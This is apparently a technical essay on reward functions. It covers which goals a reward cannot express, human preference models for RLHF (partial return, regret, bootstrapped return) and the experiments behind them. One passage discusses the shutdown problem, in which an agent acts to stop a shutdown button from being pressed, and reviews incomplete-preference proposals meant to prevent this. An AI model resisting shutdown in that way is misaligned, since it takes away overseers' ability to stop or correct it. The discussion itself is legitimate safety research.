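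Critics of the reward hypothesis have also pointed to goals that involve limits, risk, absolute priorities or incomparable options. Reward functions fail to express these goals for different reasons, and the reason determines which remedy can work.

### States the agent never reaches

If a coffee machine starts clean and an agent descales it every morning, the agent never sees it clogged. Two policies can both do this even though one would descale a clogged machine and the other would brew with it. The manager may well prefer the first. But with γ = 0.8 both policies have value −3/(1 − 0.8) = −15, and changing the rewards for a clogged machine changes neither value.

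Abel and colleagues describe one such case, the *steady-state* case, which need not violate any axiom. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their assumption that policies are ranked by the lotteries they produce, since the lotteries here are identical. Pitis excludes the case directly with the axiom that actions the agent never gets to take don't matter.

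People who want an agent to behave well in a supposedly unreachable state usually suspect that the agent could reach it. If a descaled machine were clogged the next morning even once in a million times, the two policies would produce different lotteries, and a reward could distinguish them. This problem therefore affects only preferences about events of probability zero.

### One hopper in the morning, the other in the afternoon

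Suppose the machine has two hoppers of beans, and the agent chooses which to use each morning and each afternoon. Beans go stale, so the manager wants each hopper used once a day. The state is the time of day. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for using the left and right hopper in the morning, and y_L and y_R the rewards in the afternoon.

| Morning | Afternoon | Manager's verdict | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
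| left | right | good | x_L + γ y_R |
| right | left | good | x_R + γ y_L |
| left | left | bad | x_L + γ y_L |
| right | right | bad | x_R + γ y_R |

Left–right beats left–left only if y_R is greater than y_L, and right–left beats right–right only if y_L is greater than y_R, so no rewards satisfy both conditions.

This is the *entailment* case of Abel and colleagues, in which making some policies optimal makes others optimal too. If left–right and right–left are both optimal, then either hopper is an optimal choice at either time of day, so left–left and right–right are also optimal. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't prevent this. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which, but the state records only its position.

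The preference violates Temporal γ-Indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink the gap between two futures but not reverse their order. Let A be the afternoon step with the right hopper and B the one with the left. If t is a morning with the left hopper, the manager prefers t·A to t·B, so A must be better than B. If t is a morning with the right hopper, she prefers t·B to t·A, so B must be better than A. Bowling and colleagues mention only one of these mornings in their proof, but the contradiction depends on both. A manager who always wanted the right hopper in the afternoon would satisfy the axiom.

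The task becomes expressible if the manager only wants the left hopper used *at least* once. A reward of 1 for left and 0 for right then gives left–left a return of 1 + γ, left–right 1, right–left γ and right–right 0, so all three acceptable days have higher returns than the unacceptable one. The three can't have equal returns, though, because any rewards that made them equal would give right–right the same return.

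Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether any reward function expresses a given task in a given environment. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each requirement of the task is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the rewards, and linear programming either finds a solution or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

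### Limits on an average

Designers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. A *constrained* objective expresses this with a separate reward for each quantity. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, mentions governments that want to contain a virus without ruining the economy, and cars that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

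Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that chooses L or R twice, with these totals:

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise expected r₁ while keeping expected r₂ at 0 or above, and any lottery that respects the limit is better than any that doesn't. Let A be the lottery ½RL + ½RR and let B be LL for certain. A averages 0.5 on r₁ and 0 on r₂. B averages 1 and −1, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now mix each of them equally with RR:

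| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ½A + ½RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ½B + ½RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the second has more r₁, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. The reversal happens because RR's surplus of r₂ makes up for B's deficit, while A had no deficit.

Continuity also fails, although the example from Bowling and colleagues needs a correction. They use RR as the outcome that breaks the limit, but under their payoffs RR has an r₂ of 1, and LR is the outcome that breaks it. Let D be ½LR + ½RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. A is better than D, which is better than LR, so continuity requires some mixture pA + (1 − p)LR to be exactly as good as D. The mixture has an expected r₂ of −(1 − p), so for every p below 1 it breaks the limit and is worse than D. At p = 1 it is A, which is better than D.

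Szepesvári's example shows how such a goal affects behaviour. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The expected second reward must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it should move right from there with probability 0.25, and if it starts there 60% of the time, with probability 2/3.

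The best policy therefore randomises and depends on where the agent is likely to start. Under a single Markov reward with ordinary discounting, some deterministic policy is always best from every state, so no such reward can make the constrained solution the only optimal one. Adding λ times the second reward to the first doesn't help. Moving would earn 1 − λ and staying would earn 0, so the agent would always move if λ < 1 and never move if λ > 1. At λ = 1 every policy is equally good, including those that break the limit.

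### Making up for bad luck

In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The designer wants a high total but dislikes variance. If the chance is a fair coin toss and the score is the expected total minus three times the variance, the possible plans compare as follows:

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
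|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| opposite of the toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| same as the toss | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Suppose a coin toss gives 0 or 1, and the best plan is to take action 1 after a 0 and action 0 after a 1. If the state doesn't record the toss, every Markov reward has an optimal policy that ignores it, so no Markov reward can make this plan the only optimal one.

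Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to Temporal γ-Indifference and propose adding the missing information to the state. Once the state contains the toss, a reward of 1 for the opposite choice makes the right plan optimal. That reward still doesn't express the designer's ranking, because the ranking also violates Independence. A certain total has no variance, so a certain total of 2 scores 2 and ranks above a certain total of 1. Mixing each equally with a certain total of 1 reverses the ranking, because the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second scores 1.

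Other goals about the total satisfy Independence. Suppose the designer wants the total to be exactly 1 and cares about nothing else. Giving utility 1 to histories with that total and 0 to the rest satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. If the state includes the running total, a reward can express the whole ranking. Abel and Ho point to work on "stock augmented" decision-making, which can handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

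### Absolute priorities

Someone who accepts no risk of a scalding for the sake of better coffee violates Continuity, like the manager who would accept no risk of vinegar. With good coffee worth 3 and bad coffee 1, let a scalding be worth −M. For bad coffee to be better than good coffee with a probability ε of a scalding, M has to satisfy

3(1 − ε) − εM < 1, or M > 2/ε − 3.

M must be above 197 for a risk of 1 in 100 and above 1,999,997 for a risk of 1 in a million, and no finite M is large enough for every risk.

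Hausner showed in the 1950s that, without Continuity, a ranking that satisfies the other three axioms still has an expected utility, but the utility is a *vector* (a list of numbers). The comparison is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. Vectors are ranked by their first numbers, and later numbers matter only when all earlier ones are tied.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend the result to sequences of steps. They add a version of Memorylessness that also allows steps after which nothing matters. The four conditions hold exactly when there are vectors r(t) and matrices Γ(t) with

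u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t) u(h), where u(ε) = 0.

The matrix Γ(t) replaces the discount. It has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above the diagonal, so a lower priority never affects a higher one. Γ(t) is zero for a step that ends the trajectory.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers the vector needs. The three authors therefore add an axiom called *Safety First*, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If Continuity holds among the safe lotteries, two numbers suffice. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility) and the disaster gets (−1, 0), so the first number for a lottery is minus the probability of disaster. For an ordinary step t followed by a future with utility (u₁, u₂), the result is

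u(t·h) = (u₁, (1 + u₁) r(t) + γ(t) u₂).

If there is a 10% risk of a scalding in the future, u₁ is −0.1, and this morning's good coffee adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the second number. The coffee adds nothing in the other 10% of cases because all histories that contain a scalding are equally bad.

Lexicographic goals are easier to work with than constrained ones. The three authors prove that there is a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as with a single reward. They attribute this difference from constrained goals to Independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy. Their proof assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(t) is below 1. Under Safety First, the entry for safety is 1 for an ordinary step, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover Safety First.

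### Options that can't be compared

A reward function ranks any two trajectories or ties them, since one total is larger or the two are equal. A person may be unable to compare two trajectories, and a tie can't always represent this. Suppose the manager prefers good coffee g to bad coffee b, but can't compare either of them with g·g, two good coffees after which the machine is scrapped. Ties would require u(g) = u(g·g) = u(b), which contradicts her preference for g over b.

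Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory for people whose preferences are incomplete. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, inaccurate as a description and hard to accept even as an ideal. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which was false as stated, by showing that it holds under stronger conditions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

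*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving artificial agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

The motivation comes from an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, an agent that can influence a shutdown button will try to keep it from being pressed if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press. It will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. An indifferent agent would come to prefer either prospect if that prospect were slightly improved. But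 if the agent cannot compare the two, its lack of preference can survive such improvements, as it does for the manager who can compare neither g nor b with g·g.

A set of utility functions can represent these preferences. Each function adds a number f(n) to the total reward of a trajectory of length n, and the set contains one function for every possible choice of f. Trajectories of the same length receive the same f(n), so all the functions rank them by total reward. When two trajectories differ in length, some choices of f rank one higher and some the other, so the agent has no preference between them.

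Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes training such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to choose among lengths at random. Because this reward depends on earlier choices, it isn't Markov, and it is used to instil the preferences rather than to express them. Thorstad objects that such solutions greatly reduce performance (a high "safety tax"), and that the arguments for needing them rest on assumptions nobody has yet adequately supported.

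### What the remedies cost

A slightly larger state solves the hopper problem. We can split "afternoon" into "afternoon after left" and "afternoon after right", and give a reward of 1 for switching hoppers. A *reward machine* works similarly. It is a reward function with a small memory that it updates at each step. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce the hopper ordering and Markov rewards can't. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer's state to record more than the environment needs for its transitions.

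But the memory can grow quickly. If the right choice depends on the last ten hoppers, each state needs up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the agent may have to learn separately what to do in each. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason to focus on Markov rewards. The designer also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Recording the whole history avoids that problem, but then the fifth axiom restricts nothing, and the reward can be as complicated as the ranking itself.

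Adding memory to the state cannot fix a violation of the first four axioms, because those axioms concern lotteries over complete histories, which already contain everything a larger state could record. Constrained goals, variance penalties, absolute priorities and incomparable options therefore need something other than a single reward, unless the designer only needs the reward to make the best behaviour optimal in one particular environment.

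Vector rewards are the obvious candidate, but what they can express depends on the rule for comparing them. For the hoppers, one reward could count uses of the left hopper and another uses of the right, with a day acceptable only if both counts reach 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies tasks of this kind, and Bowling and colleagues credit Miura with a proof that vector rewards can express strictly more than single ones. But if the manager also wants to maximise something within such limits, she faces the randomised policies of Szepesvári's example. Lexicographic comparison avoids these but doesn't solve the hopper problem, because two futures still keep the same order whatever past they share.

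Lexicographic comparison also allows no trade-offs between priorities. If descaling carries a slightly lower risk of scalding than brewing, an agent that puts avoiding scalds first will never make coffee. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman accept that goals without trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may suffice in a known environment. For example, if no choice between good and bad coffee involves a scalding risk below 1 in 100, M = 200 is enough.

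The remaining reply is that the preference is irrational and the designer should give it up. This objection is partly persuasive for constrained goals. In the example with L and R, the designer prefers ½B + ½RR to ½A + ½RR. But if the toss then selects B, she would rather have A. If she plans to swap, she is choosing ½A + ½RR, which she likes less. Yet someone who runs hundreds of machines under a limit on their average can answer that the surplus from the other machines is real, so she has no reason to swap. The objection fails for the hopper preference, which satisfies all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. That preference violates Temporal γ-Indifference, but this is a condition for a simple reward, and violating it doesn't make wanting fresh beans less reasonable.

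Psychologists have shown that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That reply is fair for mistakes people would correct on reflection, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. It is weaker for someone who understands the axioms and still refuses to trade safety for coffee, or to compare two things that seem incomparable. An algorithm that learns from human choices has only behaviour as data, so even if the goal satisfies every axiom, the algorithm needs a correct account of how people's choices depart from that goal.

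## Three ways to score an unfinished trajectory

The axioms describe a person's preferences over whole futures, but a learner sees only which of two clips the person chose. To infer those preferences from the choices, the learner needs a formula for how people score a clip. Researchers have proposed three, which differ in whether the score includes what happens after the clip ends and whether it rewards good outcomes or good decisions.

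### The formulas

The first score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards along the clip. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, and nearly everyone who later learned rewards from clips followed them, according to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Knox and colleagues proposed a score that looks at decisions instead. Let V\*(s) be the optimal value of state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards:

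Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′), summed over next states s′.

The *advantage* of an action is Δ\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Adding up the advantages along a clip (s₀, a₀, …, s_T) gives the second score:

cumulative advantage = Δ\*(s₀, a₀) + … + Δ\*(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Its negative is the *regret* of the clip, the total expected reward that its decisions threw away.

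Marklund and Van Roy proposed the third score, which adds the value of the final state to the partial return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(s_T).

This V has no star because it is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The term "bootstrapped" comes from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm often adds its own estimate of the remaining rewards to the sum it has measured so far. Any of the three scores can be used in the logistic formula for choice probabilities.

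### A robot looking for treasure

In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. Trajectory A takes one step to the left and trajectory B takes two steps to the right. Each step has a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B. A person who thinks the left side is a dead end will still prefer B, which gets closer to the treasure. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

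To calculate the other scores, suppose the grid is a single row of seven cells, numbered from the left. The robot starts in cell 2 and the treasure is in cell 7. Collecting the treasure earns 10 and ends the task. A therefore stops in cell 1 and B in cell 4.

If both ends are walls, a robot in cell c needs 7 − c moves to reach the treasure, so V\*(c) = 10 − (7 − c) = c + 3. If the row wraps around, cell 1 is one move from the treasure and cell 2 is two moves away, so their values rise to 9 and 8. Cell 4 keeps its value of 7 because going right is still the shortest route.

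| | A, walls | B, walls | A, wraps | B, wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the final cell | 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Value of the starting cell | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

If both people judged by partial return, each would choose A about 73 times in 100. Under either of the other scores, they choose differently even though they have the same goals and differ only in their beliefs. The person who believes in walls chooses B about 88 times in 100, and the person who believes in wrapping chooses A about 95 times in 100.

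In chess, if winning is all that matters, two clips from the middle of a game both have a partial return of 0, yet most players would readily choose between them by looking at the position at the end of each clip. Marklund and Van Roy add that a person may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses a queen, although they want the queen gone only because that helps them win.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, so it has received no penalty. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped, so it receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher partial return, but few people would prefer it.

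### How the scores are related

In the treasure example, the gap between A and B is the same for the bootstrapped return as for the cumulative advantage. This follows from a short calculation by Knox and colleagues for *deterministic* settings, in which each action has only one possible result. There Q\*(s_t, a_t) is just r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_{t+1}), so the advantage of a step is

Δ\*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_{t+1}) − V\*(s_t).

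When we add these up along a clip, the value of every state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive:

cumulative advantage = partial return + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀).

Regret is therefore the optimal value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return, provided that return uses optimal values. For A with walls, regret is 5 − 3 = 2.

If two clips start in the same state, V\*(s₀) cancels from the comparison, so the two scores predict the same choice between them. If the clips end in the same state, their final values cancel, so the bootstrapped return and the partial return predict the same choice. All three scores agree when the clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, because no more reward can be earned after that.

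The scores separate when starting states differ or when chance plays a part, and the coffee machine shows both. The machine runs for ever without discounting, so its state values are the relative values 0.96 (clean) and −3.84 (clogged), and advantages count each reward relative to the average of 1.8. One-morning clips then score as follows:

| Clip | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
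|---|---|---|---|
| clogged, brew, clogged | 1 | −0.8 | −2.84 |
| clogged, descale, clean | −3 | 0 | −2.04 |
| clean, descale, clean | −3 | −4.8 | −2.04 |
| clean, brew, clean | 3 | 0 | 3.96 |
| clean, brew, clogged | 3 | 0 | −0.84 |

For the first two clips, totals predicted that an office worker would pick brewing 98 times in 100. Under both of the other scores, descaling is ahead by 0.8, and the worker would pick it about 69 times in 100.

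The agent descales the machine in both the second and third clips, but only the second machine needed it. The bootstrapped returns are equal, because the reward for descaling and the future after it are the same in both clips. The cumulative advantages differ by 4.8, because descaling a clean machine is a waste. So the bootstrapped return measures how well things go from the start of the clip onward, while the cumulative advantage measures how well the agent handled the situation it was given.

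### Whether luck should count

The last two clips in the table contain the same decision, to brew with a clean machine. That is the right choice, so both clips have a cumulative advantage of 0, but in one the machine happened to clog. A person who judges by bootstrapped return will 99 times in 100 prefer the clip in which the machine stayed clean, while a person who judges by cumulative advantage has no preference.

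With chance in play, the relation between the scores gains a term. Call the *luck* in a step the amount by which its result beats expectations:

luck = r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_{t+1}) − Q\*(s_t, a_t).

The bootstrapped return with optimal values is then V\*(s₀) plus the cumulative advantage plus the total luck. For brewing with a clean machine, the luck is 1.2 if the machine stays clean and −3.6 if it clogs, again counting rewards relative to the average. The machine stays clean three times as often as it clogs, so the luck averages to zero, as it must.

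Knox and colleagues compare this to a lottery ticket, which is usually a bad purchase but occasionally pays. One of their examples offers a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Suppose the win is worth 9, so the gamble loses 0.5 on average. Nothing follows either action, so partial and bootstrapped return coincide:

| Clip | Partial or bootstrapped return | Cumulative advantage |
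|---|---|---|
| gamble and win | 9 | −0.5 |
| play safe | 0 | 0 |
| gamble and lose | −10 | −0.5 |

Someone who judges outcomes ranks the winning gamble first, while someone who judges decisions ranks the safe action first. If the prize rises to 11, the gamble becomes the better decision, with a cumulative advantage of 0 against −0.5 for the safe action, but the order of the outcomes stays the same.

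It is reasonable to prefer winning a bet to losing it, even if the bet was foolish, and also reasonable to prefer that an agent not make the bet. Pitis raised this ambiguity as an objection to ranking trajectories at all. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the wording of the question can push them towards one or the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting both kinds of judgement, since one shows that winning the lottery is better than losing it and the other shows that buying the ticket was unwise. A learning algorithm still needs information about which kind of judgement it has received.

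### What the scores assume about beliefs

The partial-return model assumes that a person judges only what the clip shows, so their beliefs about the environment don't affect their choice. Marklund and Van Roy find this implausible. They point to the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the rewards learned under this model partly reflected rewards that people anticipated, which suggests that people were considering what would happen after the clip ended.

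Cumulative advantage takes the person's beliefs into account, but it demands a lot of the person. To judge a decision, they must have in mind how the environment responds to each action and how the best possible agent would continue. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes people can tell optimal clips from suboptimal ones, and that this is less true where people have little expertise. Recovering rewards from such judgements also requires the person's beliefs to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often build AI systems for decisions they can't make well themselves.

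Under the bootstrapped return, V can be any function of the state. It can reflect a false belief about wrapping grids, or a correct belief that the agent will keep playing badly. The person needs some expectation of what comes next, but doesn't need to know the best continuation. If the learner's model treats V as a separate unknown, the learner doesn't need to know where that expectation came from.

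The remaining assumption is that watching the clip doesn't change V. Suppose the person who believes in wrapping sees the robot in cell 1 move left, hit a wall and stay in cell 1. If their beliefs don't change, this clip has a bootstrapped return of −1 + 9 = 8, while a clip of the robot moving right from cell 1 to cell 2 has a return of −1 + 8 = 7, so the person should still prefer the failed move. A more sensible person would notice the wall and lower the values of cells 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. They would then prefer the move right, which has a return of 4, to the failed move, which has a return of 3. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension for such cases, in which the person is unsure of the transition probabilities and updates their beliefs while watching.

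Cumulative advantage does no better with the stubborn believer. Moving left from cell 1 is the best action if the grid wraps, so the failed move gets a perfect score of 0 regardless of what the robot actually ran into.

### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people. They recruited 143 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the game. Each move has a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

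The workers learned these rewards as sums of money, so the experimenters knew the true reward function and could compute every score, which is impossible when the rewards are still to be learned. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The experimenters discarded data from 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and from 35 more who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

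Knox and colleagues measured how well each score predicts choices using the *cross-entropy loss*, the sum that a learner minimises when it fits rewards, averaged over the choices. The loss was 0.693 for guessing, 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for regret. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the recorded choice. The probabilities look low partly because the experimenters deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree. Regret still lowered the loss from the guessing level by about 1.6 times as much as partial return did.

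A further analysis shows where the improvement came from. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more. Knox and colleagues then fitted a model with separate weights for the optimal value of the starting state, the partial return, and the optimal value of the final state:

| | Starting value | Partial return | Final value |
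|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

This model had a loss of 0.548, lower than either of the others. People gave the final state almost as much weight as the rewards in the clip, which is strong evidence against partial return. The weight on the starting state is about halfway between what the bootstrapped return and regret predict, so it doesn't support one over the other. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state could let their model account for this behaviour.

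Regret, the better score, also led to better policies when the training set was small. Knox and colleagues divided the choices into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each set under each score, and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They measured each policy by the true rewards, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1. With 180 or more choices, both scores always produced policies above 0.9. With about 90 or fewer, regret produced such policies more often than the other score.

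Partial return performed this well only because the experimenters had collected extra comparisons to help it. These included some in which one clip ended early, because comparing clips of equal length can't show whether an additional move is good or bad. Without the early-ending clips, the policy learned under partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the one learned under regret scored 0.999.

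Knox and colleagues also tried the bootstrapped return with optimal values, which they call expected return. Regret matched or beat it in learning rewards from the human choices at every training set size, but their comparison of predictive losses doesn't include expected return. The experiment also doesn't show how people choose when their beliefs are wrong, since the workers had just learned the rules of the game and the analysis used the correct final values.

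### Teaching people to use a score

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to use a score the researchers had chosen, rather than looking for the one people already use. They used the same delivery game and tried three interventions. In the first, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. In the second, people learned to calculate a score and practised choosing by it. In the third, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

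One of two follow-up experiments trained people in the delivery game but collected their choices in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The other used a version of the delivery game with tunnels that lead to random places, and changed the question. This randomness makes regret differ from the sum of the partial return and the change in optimal value, so the tunnel experiment treated that sum as a separate target, called *change in expected return*. The question for this target was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

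The table gives the share of choices that the target score predicts correctly if people always choose the clip with the better score.

| Intervention | Target score | People (treated / control) | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on screen | regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
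| Training | regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, tunnels | change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, tunnels | regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

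Displaying a score worked for both targets, but it requires knowing the true rewards, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Training also worked for both within the same game, but in the new game it worked only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue because people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In the tunnel game, neither question moved choices significantly towards its own target, and the question meant for change in expected return moved them towards regret.

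In most conditions, reward functions learned from the influenced choices produced near-optimal policies more often than those learned from the control group's choices. Training in partial return within the same game was an exception. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the problem at least partly to having too few clips that end early, and results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons with such clips.

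Most of these groups were very small. The significance tests also treat the choices as separate observations, although 400 or more of them came from nine or ten people, so the smaller effects could reflect a few individuals. The control groups' results are more informative because they agree with one another and with the earlier study. In all the games without chance, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than partial return. People trained on partial return also agreed less with the rule they were taught than people trained on regret did. After training in the delivery game, the two groups rated their agreement at 4.2 and 6.3 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 7.

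This evidence supports the bootstrapped return as much as it supports regret. In the training and question experiments, both clips in a pair started in the same state, so the two scores rank them identically if transitions are deterministic and the person's values are optimal. The training for regret taught people to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the bootstrapped return with optimal values, that is, the partial return plus the optimal value of the final state.

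Only the tunnel game could distinguish change in expected return from regret. In that game, the control group's choices matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time. This gap is too small to settle whether people take luck into account, because there were only ten people and the two scores are identical for clips that never enter a tunnel.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the general bootstrapped return, in which the values may be wrong, to future work. Marklund and Van Roy tested it only on simulated people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts their model, with optimal values, as an assumption about how people choose. It seems that no experiment has yet tested whether real people with mistaken beliefs choose as the bootstrapped return predicts.

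Experimenters could run one with the treasure grid by teaching two groups the same rewards, telling only one group that the grid wraps around, and showing both groups the same clips. If the groups chose differently, partial return would fail to explain the difference. Separating the other two scores would require some pairs of clips that start in different states or show the same decision leading by chance to different outcomes.

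## Alignment as a condition on two rankings

The bootstrapped return is a formula for predicting choices between clips, but it does not specify what V, the value of a clip's final state, should be. Marklund and Van Roy add the condition that V must summarise a future the person imagines. Under this condition, the person's choices between clips reveal what they want in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy state the condition as two axioms. One concerns ⪰, the person's ranking of lotteries over infinite trajectories, and the other connects ⪰ to ⪰∂, their ranking of partial trajectories.

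### When numbers express a ranking

Write v(ℓ, γ) for the expected discounted return of a lottery ℓ under a reward function r. The function r *expresses* ⪰ if, for all lotteries ℓ and ℓ′,

ℓ ⪰ ℓ′ exactly when lim [v(ℓ, γ) − v(ℓ′, γ)] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

The limit applies to the difference between returns because each return on its own usually grows without bound. For example, when the coffee machine starts clogged, the careful policy's return exceeds the lazy policy's by 4.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 76 at γ = 0.99. The difference keeps growing, so the careful policy is better.

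When two lotteries have the same average reward, the difference in their discounted values can converge to a finite number as γ approaches 1. Under the careful policy, a clean start is worth 4.9 more than a clogged one at γ = 0.9 and 4.8 more in the limit, where the difference equals the gap between their relative values. The formula therefore compares average rewards first and uses relative value to break ties.

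Two reward sequences count as equally good if the advantage of one over the other vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The sequences 0, 2, 0, 2, … and 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … were incomparable by running totals because the lead changed at every step. With discounting, the second is ahead by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which falls to 0 in this limit, so the two are equally good.

Marklund and Van Roy consider only lotteries in which every state has a long-run frequency, so that the average reward exists. (If rewards depend on actions too, each pair of state and action needs a long-run frequency.)

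A pair of functions (r, V) expresses ⪰∂ if, for all partial trajectories h and h′, the person finds h at least as good as h′ exactly when the bootstrapped return of h is at least as large as that of h′. The two partial trajectories may differ in length. A single state s with no steps also counts as a partial trajectory, and its bootstrapped return is V(s).

### The two axioms

Axiom 1, *reward representation*, states that some reward function expresses ⪰. Marklund and Van Roy note that they could have derived this from more basic axioms in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Koopmans, but they assume it outright to focus on what else alignment requires. The Markov Reward Theorem is an obvious candidate for such a derivation, since the fifth axiom in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows average rewards as well as discounted ones, but the theorem is about rankings of lotteries over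 finite histories. Whether derived or assumed, Axiom 1 excludes people whose goals no reward function can express, such as a manager with absolute priorities.

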